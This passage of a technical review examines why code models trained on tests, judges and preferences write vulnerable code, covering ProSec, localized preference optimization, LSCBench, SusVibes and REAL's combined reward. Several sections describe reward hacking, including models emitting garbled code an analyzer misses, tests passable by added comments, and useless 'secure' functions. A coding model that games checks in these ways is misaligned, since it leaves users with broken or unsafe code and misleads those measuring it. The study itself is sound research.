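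The judge also learns by reinforcement, and loses reward for every point by which its scores differ from the human scores. If human raters gave a vulnerable program a 4 because they missed the flaw, a judge that detects the flaw and gives the program a 2 is penalized for the two-point difference. Training on such data can teach a judge to ignore vulnerabilities it can detect.

During policy training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compares each answer with the next, and the last with the first. An answer's basic reward is the average score from its two comparisons, with the ranking used to break ties. The developers adjust this reward for length, because responses otherwise grew rapidly during training. The shortest final answer in a group gets half a point more than the longest, and another half point if its basic reward is among the group's best. A similar adjustment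 applies to the model's reasoning. If the judge considers them equally helpful, a short program without a permission check can therefore earn a full point more than a long program with one, which encourages the model to leave the check out. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses the same length adjustments.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in a similar way, but used its judge in the first stage of reinforcement learning as well as in the final preference stage. The judge also applies written principles meant to guide the model on subjects such as its identity and safety. NVIDIA's description of the stage mentions no principle about vulnerabilities in code.

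Judges of this kind could assess security. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained models to judge, yes or no, whether an answer satisfies a given principle. They extracted the principles from the written comments of HelpSteer3 raters, where the most common words were clarity, accuracy and relevance. They kept a principle only if all the other raters of the same answer had raised a similar one, so a flaw that only one of three raters noticed would again be ignored. The finished model accepts any principle, however, so a developer could use it to check whether a program resists injection. The team's benchmark for how well models follow principles covers seven of them, none about security.

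For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA replaced the single overall score with an average of scores on separate rubrics. Adding security as a rubric would be simple, but as one of five it would count for only a fifth of the reward.

### Can developers see the difference?

Liu and colleagues used 207 pairs of Python programs from their benchmark, CodePrefBench, to test whether people and models can tell secure code from vulnerable code. In each pair, one program has a weakness that a static analyzer detected, and the other is a repair by OpenAI's GPT-4o that the analyzer no longer flags.

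Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair. Nearly all of the team had more than two years of programming experience, and they spent about nine minutes on each security task. A majority vote for the secure program scored 1, and a tie scored 0.5. The developers scored only 59.7% on security, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 84.9% on similar pairs that tested correctness and 74.9% on pairs that tested efficiency.

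Most of the shortfall comes from ties. The developers rated 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure, which contributes 37 of the 59.7 points. They therefore chose the secure program in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in about 3%. They reported "high" or "very high" confidence in every security judgment. Some of the ties may result from analyzer errors, since analyzers can flag harmless code.

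When raters see no difference in security, they choose between answers based on other qualities. The developers in this study knew they were judging security, but HelpSteer3 raters and arena users are not instructed to judge it. Ordinary approval therefore probably catches even fewer vulnerabilities. This is an inference, because the study measured side-by-side comparison, not whether programmers notice an insecure suggestion while they work.

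Many models did far better on the same pairs. Mistral Large 2 scored 99.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.3% and the small Gemma 2 9B 52.7%, largely because they often declined to choose. CodePrefBench was an easier test than PrimeVul, because a model only had to pick the safer of two programs and the weakness was always one that an analyzer could find. This helps explain why the best scores of these 2024 models look much stronger than those of newer models on PrimeVul.

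The models also had an instruction to compare security. Liu and colleagues trained small judges of their own. When they removed the security criterion from the prompt, accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for a judge based on Mistral Nemo, and from 91.8% to 73.9% for one based on Mistral 7B. Naming security in a judge's instructions is thus an easy improvement over scoring helpfulness alone. It may not be enough for training, though, because accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure how well a judge resists reward hacking.

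### Preference pairs built for security

Instead of hoping that raters notice vulnerabilities, developers can build pairs in which security decides the winner. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, do this automatically:

1. A general-purpose language model combines an ordinary coding task with a weakness from the CWE list to create a task that invites the weakness. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's input runs as code in another visitor's browser, the task might be to display users' comments on a web page.
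2. The model in training writes several programs for the task, and a static analyzer identifies the vulnerable ones.
3. The same model receives a vulnerable program together with the analyzer's finding, and writes several repairs.
4. A repair that the analyzer doesn't flag becomes the preferred answer, and the vulnerable program becomes the rejected one.

A model trained only on these pairs may add defences where they don't belong. It might learn to convert special characters for safe display on a web page, then do the same in a program that prints to a terminal, which would garble the text. ProSec therefore adds *ordinary pairs*, which rank the model's normal answer to the original coding task above the security repair.

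Xu and colleagues trained on both kinds of pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On a benchmark of coding tasks prone to security weaknesses, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B and from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini. Both models also solved slightly more ordinary coding problems than before.

The model needed the ordinary pairs to keep its coding ability. In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues kept all the security pairs but only a tenth of the ordinary ones. The share of vulnerable programs fell to 5.9%, but the model solved only 15.3% of coding problems, down from 42.8% before training. With 70% of the ordinary pairs, 25.6% of programs were vulnerable and the model solved 45.1% of problems.

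ProSec checks the repairs for syntax, length and analyzer warnings, but doesn't run them to see whether they still do the task. The same analyzer also appears to select the pairs and grade the finished model, so the security score isn't a held-out measure. (ProSec's scores come up again in the evaluation of SecCoderX.)

Another difficulty is that a secure program and a vulnerable one may differ by only a few tokens. The two stock lookups are identical except for the end of the query and the way it receives the symbol. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) argues that the usual loss, which covers every token, dilutes the signal from those few. Its method, *localized preference optimization*, compares the two programs and gives each token a mask value m, which is 1 where they differ and 0 elsewhere. The preference part of the loss counts only the differing tokens:

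Δ = (β / |y⁺|) · Σ m⁺ₜ log π(y⁺ₜ) − (β / |y⁻|) · Σ m⁻ₜ log π(y⁻ₜ)

L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α · Σ (1 − m⁺ₜ) log π(y⁺ₜ)

Here |y| is the length of a program and γ is the margin by which the secure version should outscore the insecure one. The last term is a *regularizer* that trains the model to reproduce the rest of the secure program, so that it keeps its ability to write working code.

The training data consist of 9,987 pairs of Python programs written by GPT-4o, one insecure and one meant to be secure, with an explanation of the weakness and its repair. Analyzers found problems in 37.4% of the programs meant to be secure. After GPT-4o revised these once in response to the warnings, the share fell to 12.7%. Before the preference stage, the model learns to write the explanation and then the secure program.

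Removing one component at a time from the training of StarCoder2-7B gave these results:

| Training | Programs with a security issue (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Full method | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| Without the mask | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Without the regularizer | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Without the explanations | 12.2 | 18.8 |

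The mask accounts for nearly all the improvement over fine-tuning. Without the regularizer, the model writes fewer flagged programs but also fewer working ones. The developers found that models trained without it tend to hack the objective by producing incoherent code or code that doesn't parse, which an analyzer may not flag. Even the full method can reduce coding ability. Mistral-7B solved 37.1% of problems after fine-tuning and 28.7% after localized preference optimization, while its share of insecure programs fell from 27.4% to 14.7%.

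CodeQL and Bandit were used both to guide the revision of the training data and to grade the results, so this measure isn't fully held out either. There is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond memorized repairs. When the developers removed from the training data every type of weakness that appears in two of the benchmarks, StarCoder2 produced insecure programs in only 16.6% of cases on the benchmark in the table.

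On the same data, DPO and SimPO did little better than supervised fine-tuning on the secure programs. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference, in favour of fine-tuning. They made 3,145 pairs by planting vulnerabilities in working solutions to contest problems, then trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, 70.2% to 77.4% of the models' programs were secure on a separate benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the rate by 13 to 17 points in every model, while DPO alone raised it by less than 4. Applying DPO after fine-tuning made three models slightly better and three slightly worse.

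Yin and colleagues explain the weakness of DPO with a small example. A model assigns probability 0.3 to the preferred program, 0.2 to the rejected one and 0.5 to a third that appears in no pair. The DPO loss can reach zero when the rejected program's probability falls to zero, even if the preferred program's probability falls to 0.2 and the third's rises to 0.8. If the rejected and third programs are both vulnerable, the total probability of vulnerable code rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Fine-tuning avoids this because its loss reaches zero only when the preferred program has all the probability.

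The comparison measured security without checking whether the programs worked, so it can't rule out that fine-tuning made some of them safer by making them do less. Its results also seem hard to reconcile with ProSec, where preference training alone halved CodeLlama's share of vulnerable programs. The source of the pairs may explain the difference. ProSec's rejected programs came from the model being trained, so training against them targeted its own mistakes. Yin and colleagues built their pairs from solutions by people and larger models, and teaching a small model to avoid vulnerable programs it would rarely have written may have little effect on its output.

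## How often code that passes its tests is insecure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often code works but is still vulnerable, like the concatenated stock lookup. It gave coding agents built on six leading models 450 programming tasks derived from real vulnerabilities, then tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood attacks. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the programs worked, but at most 25.1% for any model both worked and withstood the attacks.

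### Rewriting code that was once vulnerable

The benchmark, LSCBench, starts from 150 vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records of security flaws, and security experts reconstructed the other 35 from Java code at their own companies. For each one, Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerable code from its project and asked the agent to write it again. They removed three different amounts of code: the affected functions (155 lines on average), the affected files (1,782 lines), and a larger part of the project (4,120 lines). The instructions describe what the code must do but don't mention security.

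Two hidden test suites check the result, one with an average of 11 functional tests and the other with an average of 7 security tests. The original vulnerable code has to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code has to pass both. Every task therefore has a secure solution that passes all the functional tests.

Another check guards against security tests that only look for certain words. Wu and colleagues pasted the lines of each repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and required the security tests to reject the result. The collection that supplied the public vulnerabilities included tests that a program could pass by adding a comment. A policy trained on such tests could earn full reward by adding comments.

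| Model | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Secure share of working programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 |

If the functional test suite were used as a training reward, 72% to 82% of the programs receiving full reward would be vulnerable. Skill at writing working code is also a poor predictor of security, since Kimi-K3 wrote the most working programs but the fewest secure ones.

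A small difference in code can make a program insecure. One task asks for a Java service that attaches storage to a server by running the system command `mount`. A program can pass the command's arguments as a list, or paste them into a line of text for the shell, which interprets typed commands. If the program pastes them, an attacker who stores a path such as `/data; echo hacked` can run an extra command, because the shell treats the semicolon as the end of the first one. Four of the agents used a list. The agents running Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 pasted text, and their programs passed the same 12 functional tests.

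SQL injection, the flaw in the stock lookup, accounts for eight of the vulnerabilities. Across all six models, 81.9% of attempts at these tasks worked, but only 19.4% both worked and resisted injection.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure. They did worst on information exposure (0.7%), where a program reveals data it should withhold, and server-side request forgery (2.4%), where an attacker makes a server fetch something on the attacker's behalf. Both kinds of flaw depend on rules the agents had not been given. In one such task, the program must load a file from an address the user supplies. All six agents wrote code that would read any file on the server, including its list of user accounts, whereas the real fix allows only files in one folder.

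It's debatable whether an agent should have guessed that restriction from instructions that never mention it. But leaving out both kinds of flaw would raise the average share of working, secure programs only from about 21% to 23%.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models with one sentence added to the prompt, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three models, to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, but by only 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of working programs changed by about 3 points at most. Three of the models could therefore write considerably safer code than they did by default, although most of their programs still did not work or were insecure.

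### A timing leak in a password check

An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, tests agents on adding features to existing Python projects. To build it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026) started with about 20,000 recorded fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source software and kept the Python fixes that also changed the project's tests. For each one, they restored the project to its state just before the fix, deleted the affected feature, and asked an agent to add it. The resulting 186 tasks come from 100 projects and cover 79 types of weakness.

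The functional tests come from the project before the vulnerability was repaired, and most of the security tests come from the repair. The functional tests are therefore close to what a typical repository-task reward would use, and they had already failed to detect the vulnerability.

One task comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python. The agent has to write the function that compares a password with the stored record. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced a function that works, in simplified form, like this:

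```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        return False
    return slow_hash_matches(password, stored)
```

Django stores each password as a *hash*, a scrambled form that is deliberately slow to compute. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django computes a hash anyway, so that the reply takes about as long as it would for a real account. But some real accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners sign in through another service. For those accounts, the function above skips the hash and returns immediately. An attacker can try a list of usernames and learn from the unusually fast replies which of these accounts exist, which helps with targeted phishing.

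The secure version computes a hash of throwaway text before it returns `False`. Since both versions return the same value for every input, no test of return values can distinguish them. A security test has to measure how long the code takes to run or check that it computed the hash.

Security tests can reject safe programs. Wu and colleagues examined a Django test in SusVibes that checks for a call to a particular defensive function, so a program that achieved the same protection differently could fail. Zhao and colleagues had five engineers review the security tests for this problem. The engineers judged that 6.5% of the tests depended on the original developer's implementation, and they revised these and others that might reject some safe programs.

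Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the agent framework SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest share of any combination of model and framework. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working programs were vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro, in the same framework, had the highest share of code that was both working and secure, at 12.9%.

All these runs already included a general reminder to follow good security practice. When Zhao and colleagues also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, Claude's joint score rose only to 15.1%. Warnings helped these models less than they helped most of the models in LSCBench, possibly because these models are from 2025.

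### Short functions and ordinary requests

Agents and models do much better on small, self-contained tasks like those in CWEval, where programs are about ten lines long. One CWEval test checks for *path traversal*, in which an attacker asks for a file outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The test creates real files, runs the program and checks what it returns. In the Qwen team's results, about 65% to 81% of working programs also passed CWEval's security tests, compared with 18% to 28% on LSCBench. LSCBench used newer models from the same four companies and others, so the lower rates on LSCBench probably reflect harder tasks rather than worse models.

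*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an expanded version of Alibaba's SecCodeBench, with 98 cases in five languages, 53 of them in Java. All the cases come from vulnerabilities in the company's internal code, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. In some cases the model must write a new function, and in others it must repair a vulnerable one.

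If a program fails the functional tests, the model receives the error messages and gets up to three more attempts. Only working programs go on to the security tests. The scores therefore measure performance after some debugging and aren't directly comparable with first-attempt scores such as func-sec@1. For flaws that are hard to test by running code, such as weak cryptography, a panel of language models votes on the verdict. The technical report describes the design, and Chen and colleagues publish model scores separately on a leaderboard.

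One of the repair cases shows how much a security test depends on which attacks its author chose. The vulnerable function measures the delay to another computer by pasting the computer's name, in single quotation marks, into a shell command. Semicolons, pipes and backticks have no special meaning inside single quotation marks, so attacks that rely on them fail. But a single quotation mark in the name closes the quotation, and the shell runs whatever command follows. The security tests include this attack among several others. Without it, the vulnerable function would pass unchanged and earn any reward based on those tests.

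LSCBench and SusVibes start from past vulnerabilities, but in *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from harmless-sounding requests. They had a language model write Python tasks related to each of 25 dangerous weaknesses and remove any mention of attacks. They then kept tasks for which a model's code triggered a warning from Semgrep, a static analyzer. A model also wrote functional tests and was told not to test security.

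On 250 such tasks, Semgrep flagged 23% of programs on average, even when the prompt asked for secure code and listed the relevant weaknesses. Of all the programs, 12.7% passed their tests but were flagged. For the GPT models, Semgrep flagged more than 13% of the programs that passed.

Einstein and colleagues then used Semgrep's warnings to improve the instructions a model receives before each task. This reduced the rate of flagged programs by up to 48%, while the share that passed their tests stayed about the same. They also used Semgrep to grade the results, so the improvement wasn't measured with a held-out tool.

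### Why the rates differ so much

| Benchmark | Code to write | Choice of tasks | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | About 10 lines | Small tasks, each with a known insecure solution | 19% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SecureForge | One Python file | Requests that had already led a model to write flagged code | Over 13% (GPT models, with security instructions) |
| SusVibes | 175 lines on average | Features that developers once wrote with a vulnerability | 79% (Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent) |
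| LSCBench | 155 to 4,120 lines on average | Past vulnerabilities, with a preference for large repairs and large projects | 72% (Claude Fable 5) |

All four sets concentrate on tasks where a vulnerability is likely, so none of these percentages estimates how much everyday AI-written code is insecure. LSCBench is the most selective. Wu and colleagues favoured publicly recorded vulnerabilities whose repairs touched many files and lines, because these are harder to get right.

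Einstein and colleagues studied a setting closer to everyday use, examining 203 Python tasks from recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In 22 of them (11%), the changed files had at least one new Semgrep warning afterwards. This figure ignores whether the code passed any tests, and it may be too high or too low because Semgrep can flag safe code and miss vulnerabilities.

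The benchmarks can also understate the problem. Most of their security tests check for one known flaw per task, and a program that avoids it may contain another. In SecureForge, a program with a flaw that Semgrep doesn't recognize counts as secure.

### Why one program needs both scores

Many earlier studies tested security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, so a method could get credit for safer code that no longer worked. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, checked whether this had happened with four well-known methods from 2023 and 2024. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune the model, CodeGuard+ steers which tokens the model generates, and PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until an analyzer finds no problems in the code.

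In one test, DeepSeek-Coder had to create a given number of text files in a given folder and write a random digit in each. Its program worked but didn't check the folder's name, so an attacker could make it write elsewhere on the disk. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote a function that created no files and returned the number it had received. This function is a real example of the useless but secure program in the four-rollout calculation.

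Dai and colleagues inspected by hand the cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's code worked before a security method was applied, but afterwards failed its tests while the analyzers found no vulnerabilities. The most common reason was that the vulnerable lines were gone, which explained 12 of 20 cases for SafeCoder, 21 of 31 for CodeGuard+, 52 of 69 for SVEN and 58 of 63 for PromSec. In a few other cases, the output was unrelated to the task or nonsensical, such as one word repeated over and over.

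Scoring security and correctness separately can make a method that lowers the combined score look like an improvement. PromSec improved the analyzers' security results for GPT-3.5's programs, but the share that both passed their tests and had no warnings fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

The choice of analyzer matters as well. For one model trained with SafeCoder, CodeQL rated 98.8% of programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and a third analyzer, Bearer, 65.4%. When Dai and colleagues checked 44 programs by hand, they found that each of the three analyzers had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Two language models used as detectors had the opposite problem, with false alarms in nearly half the cases. (The FALCON experiments measure CodeQL's errors in more detail.)

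Dai and colleagues used mostly small, older models, and none of the four methods is reinforcement learning. Their criticism still applies to some of the preference-training results. ProSec, for example, measured vulnerabilities on one benchmark and coding ability on another, so its scores can't show how many of the safer programs still worked correctly.

### Does working against tests make code less secure?

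The benchmarks show a gap between how often code works and how often it is secure, but not what causes it. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests could cause it, but they did not test this. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer to testing it in *When Talk Isn't Code*, with an experiment that varied whether a model could use tests while it worked.

Researchers asked 15 models to write four kinds of network software and then attacked the programs. In the first condition, the model had one attempt and couldn't run its code. In the second, it could run commands and had five to eight functional tests, and it got up to three rounds to repair its program if it failed them. A third condition added a full list of security requirements.

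One of the programs forwards web requests. An attacker can send it a request with contradictory information about the request's length, to try to make the forwarder and the server behind it treat the request as ending in different places. Such attacks succeeded 25% of the time against programs MiniMax-2.5 wrote without tests, and 42% of the time against those it wrote when it had tests. Li and colleagues suggest that repairing code to pass the tests can introduce new weaknesses in the same part of the program.

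This result is very weak evidence. Each percentage comes from four attacks on each of three programs, so the increase is from 3 successful attacks in 12 to 5 in 12. If tests made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about two times in three. The cause of the increase is also uncertain. Every program passed the tests at the first official check, so there was no repair round, and the agent made any repairs while it was still working. Its access to the command line also changed at the same time as its access to the tests. For the median model, the success rate of these attacks was 0% in both conditions.

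The change was much larger for another program in the same experiment, which reassembles data that arrives in fragments. It should discard the data if fragments overlap, because attackers use overlaps to slip content past filters. Without tests, at most 9% of attacks succeeded against any model's versions of this program. With tests, Kimi-2.6 wrote three versions that passed every functional test, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. These versions ordered and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the instructions included that rule. With the full security requirements, only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

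That difference is larger and harder to dismiss, but it comes from three programs per condition for one model and task, picked from about 60 such combinations. For the median model, the success rate of attacks on the reassembly programs fell slightly with tests, from 2% to 0%.

The results were more consistent for programs that look up internet addresses. To make forged replies harder, these programs can randomly vary the capitalization of the name they look up and reject any reply whose capitalization doesn't match. When Li and colleagues asked 14 models which security checks such a program needed, 13 mentioned this one. But none of the 42 programs the models wrote from the full security requirements included it, because the requirements had left it out. After Li and colleagues added it to the requirements, the forgery attack succeeded in 13 of 38 attempts, down from 42 of 42. Lack of knowledge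 about the check was therefore not the main obstacle, which fits the effect of the one-sentence reminder in LSCBench.

Test-based training could produce this behaviour, since it rewards a model only for what the task and tests require. Training on human-written code could also produce it, because the model learns the mistakes in that code. When Wu and colleagues examined failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This suggests that the code the models learned from is at least part of the cause.

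Comparing successive models doesn't settle the question either. In SusVibes, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about twice as many working programs as Gemini 2.5 Pro when both used SWE-agent. But on tasks that all four tested models solved, an average of 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's working programs were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. We would expect this if training had improved function and neglected security, but the two models may also differ in data, size and many other ways.

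The developers of most models in these benchmarks haven't disclosed their training rewards in enough detail to tell these explanations apart. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on the same tasks with different rewards, as in the experiments with REAL.

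## REAL: unit tests combined with a static analyzer

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same models on the same tasks, using a different reward for each copy: unit tests alone, a static analyzer alone, or both together. They call the combined method REAL, for "Reinforcement rEwards from Automated program anaLysis".

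On a set of database tasks, training a 7-billion-parameter model on tests alone raised the share of working programs from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share in which the analyzer found no vulnerability fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. With the combined reward, 85.9% of the programs worked and the analyzer flagged none. On another set covering more kinds of weakness, training the same model on tests alone did much less harm.

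### Tracing input to dangerous calls

Yao and colleagues wrote their own analyzer, which they call the *detector*, after finding CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on one of their datasets. The detector covers 18 weakness types from the CWE list, including SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and missing permission checks.

Most of the detector's checks use *information flow analysis*. A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters the program, and a *sink* is a call where that data could do damage. The detector reports a vulnerability if data can travel from a source to a sink without *sanitization*, a step that makes the data harmless.

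Take a version of the stock lookup that builds its query in two steps:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM stocks"
query = query + " WHERE symbol = '" + symbol + "'"
cur.execute(query)
```

The detector first rewrites the program so that every assignment creates a new variable (*static single assignment form*). The first line then defines `query1`, which is fixed text, and the second defines `query2`, which depends on `query1` and `symbol`. Next, the detector follows the paths that execution can take. It flags the program because one path leads from `symbol` through `query2` to the `execute` call without sanitization. If the program bound `symbol` as a parameter, the query text would stay fixed and the detector would accept the program.

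The analysis accounts for the order of statements. If a later line replaced `query` with fixed text before the call, the detector would find no path to report. But it doesn't analyse a helper function separately for each place that calls it. If a program calls the same query-building function once with user input and once with a constant, the detector may treat both results as dangerous. Yao and colleagues consider this good enough for generated programs, which are usually short and self-contained.

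Any static analyzer has to trade missed vulnerabilities against false alarms. According to Yao and colleagues, tools such as CodeQL and Bandit emphasize precision, so most of their warnings are right. They designed their own detector to catch more vulnerabilities at the risk of more false alarms, and it recognizes sanitization only when a step matches its cautious rules. They hoped this would steer the model towards code that is easier to reason about.

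That is a reasonable choice for a reward. A vulnerable coding pattern that the detector misses gets full reward every time, and the policy can learn to use it. A false alarm reduces the reward for a safe program, but the policy can often recover it by writing the program more conventionally.

Sometimes there is no conventional way to write safe code. Suppose users can choose which column to sort a table by. SQL doesn't allow a placeholder for a column name, so a safe program checks the name against a list of permitted columns before inserting it into the query. If the detector doesn't recognize this check, it flags the program. The policy could then get its reward by writing a program that fetches all the rows and sorts them in Python, which is safe but slow on a large table.

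### The combined reward

Let q be 1 if the detector finds nothing in a program and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of unit tests the program passes. The reward is

r = α · q + (1 − α) · p

with r = −1 for any program that doesn't run, for example because of a syntax error or an exception. Yao and colleagues describe the two scores as averaged, which makes α one half.

As in the earlier four-rollout example, a working lookup earns 1 if it binds its parameter and 0.5 if it concatenates.

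The −1 penalty discourages broken code, but it also makes an unfamiliar defence riskier to try. Suppose a policy can reliably write a working concatenated query, which earns 0.5. When it tries binding parameters instead, it earns 1 with probability s and otherwise raises an exception and earns −1, so its average reward is 2s − 1. Binding has a higher average reward only if s is above 75%. If a failed attempt earned 0 instead of −1, the threshold would be 50%.

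Yao and colleagues trained the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO). PPO trains an additional model, the *critic*, to predict the reward from the text written so far, whereas GRPO compares each program with others written for the same task. With REAL's settings, and ignoring a small KL penalty, each token's advantage is the program's final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token.

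In principle, this can assign blame more precisely than GRPO, which gives every token in a program the same advantage. A good critic would predict an average reward until the program starts to concatenate, and a lower reward afterwards. The tokens up to that choice would get a negative advantage, and later tokens would get one near zero.

Two of the datasets concern security:

- **SecCodePLT+** has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. It extends an existing benchmark, SecCodePLT, with detectors for 17 weakness types.
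- **SafeSQL** has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all involving database queries open to SQL injection. Yao and colleagues wrote seed programs by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turn them into further tasks.

A third dataset, APPS+, contains 2,038 contest-style problems for training and 519 for testing. For this dataset, the quality score comes from MyPy, which checks Python programs for missing or inconsistent type information, so the score measures maintainability rather than security.

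### Results for the three rewards

In the table below, a program "works" if it passes all the unit tests and is "clean" if the detector finds nothing. All figures are percentages of test tasks.

| Model | Training reward | SafeSQL: works | SafeSQL: clean | SafeSQL: both | SecCodePLT+: works | SecCodePLT+: clean | SecCodePLT+: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None (original model) | 41.2 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
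| 0.5B | Tests only | 77.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 73.2 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.5B | Detector only | 35.3 | 100 | 35.3 | 7.3 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.5B | Combined | 76.5 | 89.4 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 79.9 | 39.6 |
| 3B | None (original model) | 60.0 | 45.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 | 33.5 | 11.0 |
| 3B | Tests only | 85.9 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 76.8 | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 3B | Detector only | 55.3 | 100 | 55.3 | 15.9 | 90.2 | 12.2 |
| 3B | Combined | 84.7 | 100 | 84.7 | 73.8 | 84.8 | 60.4 |
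| 7B | None (original model) | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 |
| 7B | Tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| 7B | Detector only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 |
| 7B | Combined | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

On SafeSQL, training on tests alone made models of all three sizes better at writing working programs but much worse at writing clean ones. The share of programs that were both also fell, from 50 of the 85 tasks to 3 for the 7B model.

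On SecCodePLT+, the share of clean programs fell only from 39.0% to 34.8% for the 7B model, and the joint score rose from 11.0% to 28.7%. The fall was larger for the 0.5B model, from 36.0% to 14.0%, but its joint score rose too. The joint scores went up because so many more programs worked. To separate the two effects, we can look only at working programs and count how many were clean:

| Model | SafeSQL: original | SafeSQL: tests only | SecCodePLT+: original | SecCodePLT+: tests only |
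|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17 of 35 (49%) | 2 of 66 (3%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 14 of 120 (12%) |
| 3B | 23 of 51 (45%) | 5 of 73 (7%) | 18 of 46 (39%) | 34 of 126 (27%) |
| 7B | 50 of 55 (91%) | 3 of 74 (4%) | 18 of 49 (37%) | 47 of 128 (37%) |

For the 7B model on SecCodePLT+, training on unit tests left the share of working programs with no detected vulnerabilities at 37%. A reward that doesn't depend on security should have this effect. However, the share may have stayed the same partly by chance, because the trained model solved many tasks that the original model couldn't.

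The results on APPS+ are similar. Type annotations don't affect whether a Python program passes its tests, and training on tests alone hardly changed the share of programs that passed MyPy's checks (from 15.8% to 15.0% for the 7B model and from 14.1% to 14.6% for the 3B model).

Indifference can't explain SafeSQL, where something in the training moved all three models towards code that the detector flags.

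### Why SafeSQL and SecCodePLT+ might differ

Yao and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets, so what follows is inference from their figures.

One likely reason for the size of the effect is that every SafeSQL task offers the same choice between concatenating and binding, so a habit the policy learns on some training tasks will carry over to nearly all the test tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 weakness types, and a habit of concatenating SQL affects only a few of its tasks. In other tasks, the secure and insecure versions may be equally easy to write. For example, calling either an outdated or a modern hash function takes one line of Python.

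This doesn't explain why the models moved towards concatenation rather than away from it. The original 7B model's programs show no sign that safe queries are harder to get right and so pass less often, which would be one possible explanation. On the test tasks, 50 of its 75 clean programs worked, compared with 5 of its 10 flagged ones. The 3B model's rates were about equal, at 59% and 61%, and only the 0.5B model did noticeably better with flagged programs (46% against 37%).

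Nor do the defences conflict with the tests. Under the combined reward, the models solved just one SafeSQL task fewer than under tests alone, at every size. A policy can therefore learn to write safe queries that pass almost all the same tests. (The tests probably contain few inputs like O'Reilly, or the concatenated queries would have failed more of them.)

Lochab and colleagues showed that training tends to strengthen habits a model already has, but that doesn't fit the 7B model either. At the start, 91% of its working programs were clean, so this tendency should have led it to bind parameters even more often. Each model might have settled on one habit or the other by chance, but if both were equally likely, all three would settle on concatenation only one time in eight.

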